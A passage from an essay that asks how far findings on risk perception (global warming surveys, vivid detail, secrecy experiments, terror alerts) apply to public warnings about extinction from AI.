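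Ranney and Clark's first survey is a poor guide to AI risk for a different reason. Four-fifths of people accepted global warming with hardly any idea of how it works, but they could rely on temperature records and decades of agreement among scientists. Experts disagree much more about extinction from AI, and there are no past cases to consult. Without either kind of evidence, a listener has more reason to care how AI would kill everyone.

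The findings about detail should apply best to AI, because several of them already concern events that had not happened, such as a suspension of US-Soviet relations in 1983 and an invented illness on campus. But people can check many of the mistaken estimates in these studies against experience. Death records show that about nine in ten American deaths had natural causes, and Stanford students guessed too low even after listing those causes. No such records exist for superintelligence, so if a vivid account of how it would kill everyone raises a listener's estimate from 10% to 17%, nobody can check whether the new figure is closer to the truth.

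The secrecy experiments apply less well to AI risk. A plane really had crashed and the documents about it existed, so readers only had to wonder what the redacted parts said. When someone says they are keeping a path to an AI catastrophe secret, the listener also has to wonder whether they have an account to withhold.

Everyone in 2002 had seen a terrorist attack on television, so even a terror alert's color, such as "orange", brought a definite picture to mind. Warnings about AI lack that advantage. Terror alerts also concerned the next few days or weeks, so each month without an attack made the next alert less believable. A warning about the next decade won't lose credibility as fast. But an ignored terror alert could regain credibility if a smaller attack proved it right, while a warning about AI can't unless AI causes a lesser disaster first.
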